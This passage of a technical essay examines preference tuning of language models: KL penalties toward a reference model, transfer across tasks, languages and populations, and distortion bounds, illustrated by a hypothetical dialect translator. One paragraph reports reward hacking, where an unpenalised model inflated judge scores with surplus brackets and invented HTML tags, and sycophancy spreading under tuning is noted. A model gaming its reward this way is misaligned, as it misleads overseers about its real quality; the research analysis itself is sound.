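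Real policies don't reach a uniform distribution, because they start from a trained model and often have an imitation term. Choi and colleagues get most of their training signal from imitation and consider the flattening an acceptable tradeoff. When they used the larger model as a reference, the agent did worse. The starting weights also limit what removing the reference model can achieve. Biases against speakers of African American English persisted after ORPO, and sycophancy spread under SimPO and ORPO as well as DPO.

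### When the anchor is worth keeping

The main argument for keeping the penalty is that it limits over-optimisation, and the strength of that argument depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared training without a penalty, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation needs no reference model. It penalises large gradients, which steers the policy towards regions where the reward changes slowly. The first two rows of the table give win rates judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, and the others give accuracy on school-level mathematics problems.

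| Model and reward | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, learned reward model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, language model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rule-based check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rule-based check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

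Training without a penalty did clearly worse when the reward came from a learned reward model or an automatic judge. In the judged runs, a model without a penalty learned to get undeservedly high scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made no difference for the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. Preference tuning resembles the first two rows more than the last two, because human preferences reach a policy through learned rewards or noisy labels. However, a penalty does not reliably prevent reward hacking, which was similar at every penalty weight in the earlier experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

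Gradient regularisation could guard against reward hacking without keeping the policy close to the reference model's old behaviour. But its theoretical justification assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and it could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. No one has yet shown that it helps with default behaviour inherited from the reference model.

A developer could also penalize departures from the reference model more heavily where the reward model is least reliable. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 6.9β. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one, so the penalty for the same response would be 999β. This discourages the policy much more strongly from relying on responses that the reference model almost never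 gives.

The same property would protect the translator's default. A chi-squared penalty can be set so that an evenly split reference model leads to 84% use of B, as it does under the KL penalty at β = 0.5. With the real reference model, which uses B 5% of the time, the optimum is about 12% use of B under this chi-squared penalty, compared with 22% under the KL penalty. A stronger defence against over-optimisation therefore makes it harder for the tuned model to adopt answers that people prefer but the reference model rarely gives.

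### Current practice

Recent training recipes differ in whether they penalize drift from the reference model. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped this penalty during reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The survey of reinforcement learning methods finds that most papers still include it. Those that drop all such terms rely on other safeguards, such as clipping and filtering out prompts that give no learning signal. A model trained without the penalty at one stage may still have been tied to a reference model at another, as Olmo 3 was during DPO.

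The effect of removing the penalty also depends on the starting model. In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA team observes that arguments for removing it often concern base models that haven't been through SFT. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that even a very small penalty kept its output varied and its training stable. A specialised model can lose more without the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) keeps a penalty toward the SFT model while training a model to write crystal-structure files, so that the model doesn't lose its command of language or the required format.

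The most relevant recent case for translation is *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose developers had argued for removing the penalty, but restored the penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model. Half of the reward came from overlap with a human translation and half from a neural quality metric. On one test set, the automatic quality score rose from 0.732 after SFT to 0.741 for translation into English, and from 0.611 to 0.616 for translation out of English.

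The team doesn't report a run without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on these small gains is unknown. A more relevant problem for dialects is that the model's samples varied so little after SFT that ordinary GRPO had almost nothing to learn from, and the team drew 64 samples per prompt to compensate. If the reference model's samples contain no dialect B, removing the penalty won't add any, so the developer has to add it through SFT or through comparisons written for the purpose.

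## Whether tuned behaviour serves people beyond the raters

A policy that has lost its reference model's defaults has still learned only what some raters chose on some prompts. People will use it for other tasks, in other languages and in other countries, and whether it works well in each case is a separate question. For example, a model can apply a skill learned on forum posts to news articles, or one learned in Spanish to Latvian, and still suit only one country's readers.

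### Other tasks

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (January 2026) compared preference-tuning methods on test prompts from a different source than the training data. They trained summarisers on informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also trained question-answering models on an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with DPO, ORPO, PPO, GRPO and KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad). GPT-5-nano judged whether each model's output was better than a human-written response.

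The researchers also varied how they adapted the models to the new domain. Some summarisers had SFT on Reddit posts alone and others on a mixture of posts and news, but both groups' preference pairs all came from Reddit. A third group trained entirely on pseudo-labels, artificial preference pairs in which a larger Llama model's summary of a news article always counted as better than the human-written one. The SFT model supplied the starting weights and, for methods that use one, the reference model. The table gives Llama's win rates in summarisation.

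| Method | Reddit, after SFT on Reddit | News, after SFT on Reddit | News, after SFT on both | News, after pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

After SFT on Reddit, DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, although DPO's win rate dropped 32 points from Reddit to news and GRPO's dropped 4. DPO's win rate on news was still 22 points above its SFT model's, so much of what it learned from the Reddit pairs carried over. Its drop was larger because it had gained even more on Reddit. These results weaken Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that methods such as DPO, which train on fixed pairs, transfer poorly.

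The starting model mattered a lot. With the same preference pairs, adding news to the SFT data raised DPO's win rate on news by 10 points. Even ORPO, which uses no reference model, stayed within a point of its SFT model on news, whether or not the SFT data included news. OLMo's results were less regular. DPO hardly changed OLMo's win rate on news after SFT on Reddit alone, but the same pairs raised it from 40% to 67% after mixed SFT.

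Pseudo-labels gave the best scores on news, but those scores are weak evidence of human preferences, because the policy was trained to rank a Llama summary above a human one and GPT-5-nano made much the same comparison in the test. SFT on the larger model's summaries did slightly better than any preference method, and a tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it. The summaries also became very alike. On a scale where 0 means that all 16 samples for a prompt have the same meaning, DPO, KTO and ORPO scored 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.30 for SFT on the mixture.

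On the cooking questions, performance barely dropped, but there was little gain to transfer. The untuned Llama model had a win rate of 61.4%, and the model with SFT and DPO on engineering answers had 61.5%. The judge may also have missed that some answers fit the question poorly. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the tuned model wrote at length about smoke, grease and oven fires. The judge counted this as helpful, but a cook might not have.

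### Other languages

In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues (2025) tested whether preferences learned in some languages improve translation into others. They started from a 500-million-parameter NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages, and tuned it only on translations into Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In each of five rounds, the current model generated 65 translations of each of 8,000 English passages, and an automatic quality model scored them. The best translation of each passage became the preferred response and a randomly chosen worse one the rejected response. They then updated the model using DPO with β = 0.5.

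The table shows the results on a public test set. BLEURT, like COMET, is a neural quality metric.

| Target languages | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 used in tuning | 0.723 | 0.738 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| The 25 held out | 0.769 | 0.787 | 34.1 | 35.3 |
| The 11 held out and from other language families | 0.755 | 0.775 | 31.2 | 32.5 |

The held-out languages improved at least as much as the five in the training data. Professional translators then marked the errors in 100 passages each for two held-out languages, Japanese and Lithuanian. Weighted by severity, errors fell by 17% in Japanese and 21% in Lithuanian.

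Some of the improvement was in following rules that the tuning data could hardly have taught. Latvian respells foreign names, so George Clooney becomes *Džordžs Klūnijs*. The original model did this only sometimes, but the tuned model almost always did. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned both habits from translations of mixed quality, and that tuning strengthened the one found in better translations. If so, tuning selected among behaviours the original model already had, and it would probably help much less with a language whose conventions that model had never learned.

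However, the preferred translations were chosen entirely by scores from CometKiwi22, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations, so its biases may be what spread to the other languages. BLEURT and COMET22 scores rose as well, but both metrics were also trained on human ratings and may share those biases. The translators' error counts are better evidence that quality improved, but they wouldn't reveal a bias that causes no errors. In Jon and colleagues' tests, the closely related metric COMET largely favoured standard Arabic over the dialects. A similar bias in CometKiwi22 could push a translation model toward the standard variety even in languages where nobody had compared dialects.

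Transfer between languages can also fail. Uhlig and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning on Chinese translations improved performance in French, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, while tuning on Arabic improved it in only half of the target languages. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained base models in nine languages. Zephyr, whose SFT data were 99.9% English, became worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine. Tulu 2, whose SFT data turned out to be about 13% non-English, improved in most of them. These differences probably come from SFT more than from preference tuning.

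### Other people

Ryan and colleagues also asked whose English and whose opinions a model comes to reflect. They tested 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using the versions developers had released from each stage of training. In one test, the models were given transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to guess the secret word.

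The pretrained models did about equally badly with American, Nigerian and Indian English, guessing 5% to 8% of the words correctly. SFT improved accuracy for all three varieties, but most for American English. In one Mistral model, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference tuning changed these results much less, so most of the disparity was already present in the SFT model.

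To compare opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how each model and each country divided their answers among the options. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while its chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the chat models moved toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia.

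American raters may not have caused the shift. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for three of the four chat models. Humans supplied them for the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, but Meta never released its SFT version, so the shift could have come from either SFT or preference tuning. The pretrained models may also look less American than they are. A model that handles survey questions poorly may spread its answers evenly, which would make them resemble the answers from any country where opinion is divided.

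Sometimes a reward model's preferences don't reach the policy. The reward model behind Starling, one of the Mistral chat models, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but Starling's own ranking was much closer to those of the other Mistral models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a policy keeps its base model's preferences on subjects that the tuning prompts don't cover. However, their measurement is indirect, because they ranked countries by how predictable a sentence, such as one praising a country's flag, was to each model, and that depends partly on how common the country's name is.

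### Winning votes without serving people

Even if the raters represent the users perfectly, preference tuning can serve those users badly on average. A rater's vote shows which response they prefer, but not how much it matters to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by dividing the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give users by the average benefit the tuned policy gives them. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users.

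In their analysis, user $i$ gets a benefit $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from response $y$, and each user's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(s\,[u_i(y_1)-u_i(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $s$ measures how reliably users choose the response that benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. At $s$ = 4.6, a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time.

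Suppose 18% of the hypothetical translator's readers understand only dialect B, so they get a benefit of 1 from a translation in B and 0 from a translation in A. For the other 82%, the translations are a minor convenience, worth 0.1 in A and 0 in B. At $s$ = 4.6, A wins 50.4% of the comparisons, and collecting more votes would only confirm that lead. Yet B would give readers 2.2 times as much benefit on average (0.18 compared with 0.082).

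If each user makes just one comparison and there are enough possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.3 at $s$ = 4.6. The proof balances two groups like the ones above so that every comparison splits evenly. The votes then contain nothing that could identify the best response.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head votes, rather than giving each response a reward. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 at $s$ = 4.6. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially as $s$ increases.

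The constraint can do this much harm because it may limit the policy's choice to responses that the raters rarely compared with each other. The table is a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' example, with three responses and $s$ = 4.6.

| Response | Benefit to 95% of users | Benefit to the other 5% | Average benefit | Wins against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
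| R | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Nearly all the comparisons include R, so the reward model ranks Q above P based on how each fares against R. An unconstrained policy would produce R, and the error wouldn't matter. But if the reference model almost never produces R, a KL constraint can restrict the policy to P and Q. The policy then moves toward Q, although P gives four times the average benefit. P would beat Q by about 70% to 30% in direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any.

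The bound depends on how developers choose the pairs. This example requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution than the reference model's. If developers can also pair responses in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a later analysis by Oko and colleagues, in which the bound on RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $s$ if both responses come independently from the reference model and training caps extreme rewards. Letting the reference model write the responses thus has an advantage as well as the drawbacks described earlier, because raters then judge the responses that a constrained policy will have to choose between.

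These guarantees don't show that the constraint is harmless. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, for Nash learning with a KL penalty, the guarantee compares the policy only with others that stay at least as close to the reference model. Suppose the translator's reference model uses B 5% of the time and the policy may have a KL divergence from it of at most 0.1. The policy can then use B for at most about 17% of translations. At that limit it would have a perfect distortion of 1, even if every reader wanted B.

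### When the reference model protects breadth

The reference model can also represent users better than the raters do. A model pretrained on text from many countries may have learned a wide range of dialects and opinions, most of which a small group of raters from one country would rate poorly. Keeping the tuned policy close to such a model would preserve answers that suit people who weren't among the raters.

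Brodkey and colleagues found a similar effect with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated votes from the ratings and used them to choose one mix of coffees for everyone, within a fixed KL divergence from an even mix. The resulting mixes raised the average benefit but lowered it for several groups. The researchers also measured distortion, which compares each group's benefit with what it would get from the best single mix for that group. On average, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.12 with the even mix and 1.28 after Nash learning. Loosening the KL limit helped the population as a whole but hurt women, people aged 45 and over, and people with less coffee expertise.

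The researchers had chosen some of these groups because their tastes differed from the average. Their even mix of answers is also not a pretrained model. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated people of different ages, education and tastes in writing, and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were false, and the even mix gave them a third of the probability. Its worst-group distortion was 1.74, compared with 1.36 after Nash learning. Giving every answer some probability is useful when people's tastes differ, but it does harm when some of the answers are wrong.

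Whether a real reference model can protect people beyond the raters depends partly on which training stage it comes from. The pretrained model may be broad, but the penalty usually keeps the tuned model close to the SFT model, and in Ryan and colleagues' dialect test, SFT had already created most of the gap between dialects. A developer who wants to keep the pretrained model's breadth has to preserve it during SFT.

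The strength of the penalty matters even more. Suppose 40% of the translator's users prefer dialect B. The table applies the odds rule to a broad and a narrow reference model, first with raters who resemble the users and then with raters mostly from A's region. The last three columns give B's share at the optimum.

| Reference model's use of B | Raters' votes for B | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
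| 40% | 40% | 39% | 31% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 37% | 14% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.4% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |

With the broad reference model, B stays close to the users' 40% only when β is so large that preferences can change very little. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, B almost disappears even when the raters represent the users perfectly. Training that stops short of the optimum would keep more of B.

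The starting model should therefore have the most influence on subjects that the comparisons don't cover, and wherever β is large or training is short. The raters should have the most influence where the comparisons often contrast the options and β is small. Staying close to the reference model is better when it reflects the users, the raters don't, and the disagreement is about taste. Moving away is better when the reference model's usual answer is false, or when most users want something it rarely writes, as when 70% of readers prefer B. If the reference model and the raters are both narrow, no value of β will help. The developer then needs broader SFT data, a wider pool of raters, and candidate responses for them to compare that are as varied as those in Community Alignment.

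When users' tastes are divided, a single policy will disappoint some of them at any β. For the translator, preference matching would give everyone B 40% of the time, including the 60% who would rather read A. Brodkey and colleagues' method accounts for the groups a user belongs to, and it lowered the worst-group distortion for coffee to 1.08. Applying it to the translator would mean asking readers which dialect they want or inferring it from their settings.
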